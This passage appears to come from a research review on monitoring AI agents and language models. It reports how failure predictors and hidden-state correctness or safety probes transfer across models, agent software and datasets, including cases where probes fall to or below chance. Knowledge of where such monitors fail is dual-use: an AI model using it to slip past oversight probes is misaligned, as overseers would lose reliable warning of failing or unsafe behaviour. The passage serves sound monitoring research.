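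This transfer is encouraging, but task difficulty could explain part of it, because all the agents worked on the same benchmark and hard tasks tend to be hard for every model. The researchers also matched the false-alarm rate separately for each agent, so a developer would still need some labelled runs from a new agent to set its threshold.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues trained simple predictors on successful and failed runs of the same tasks, then applied them to different combinations of model and agent software. Within-task AUROC was at most 0.50, the chance level, in all three transfers. The predictors had also scored about 0.50 on their original agents, so they had little skill to transfer.

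Hidden-state probes are harder to move between models, because two models' hidden states can differ in length and in what each number represents. Bakker and Louizos (2026) address this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* with a fixed set of 300 or 600 reference examples. They describe each input by the angles between its hidden states and those of the reference examples, so the probe receives the same kind of list from every model. Moving the probe to a new model requires only running that model on the reference examples, without any labels.

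On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' advantage over chance, but the loss varied a lot. For identifying the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.959 on the exam questions of MMLU, and from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. For detecting unsafe replies to one set of prompts, it fell from 0.949 to 0.864, even with the original model that transferred best to others. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe trained on the target model worked well. These results show that hidden states can be compatible across models. Because the tests used questions and single replies instead of long agent runs, they don't show whether early signs of a failing run are also compatible.

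Training a predictor on the past answers of several language models may help. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that such a predictor outperformed predictors trained only on the model being evaluated. It may also have had more training data, which would explain some of its lead.

Changing the questions can reduce a probe's performance more than changing the model. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained to recognise correct answers on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Probes retrained on HaluEval scored 0.99, so the hidden states did encode correctness, but in a different direction. The paper proposes training on several datasets at once, although for GPT-2 this raised the average AUROC on other datasets only from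 0.500 to 0.503. Probes can transfer well between more similar datasets. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on school-level maths problems worked nearly as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems.
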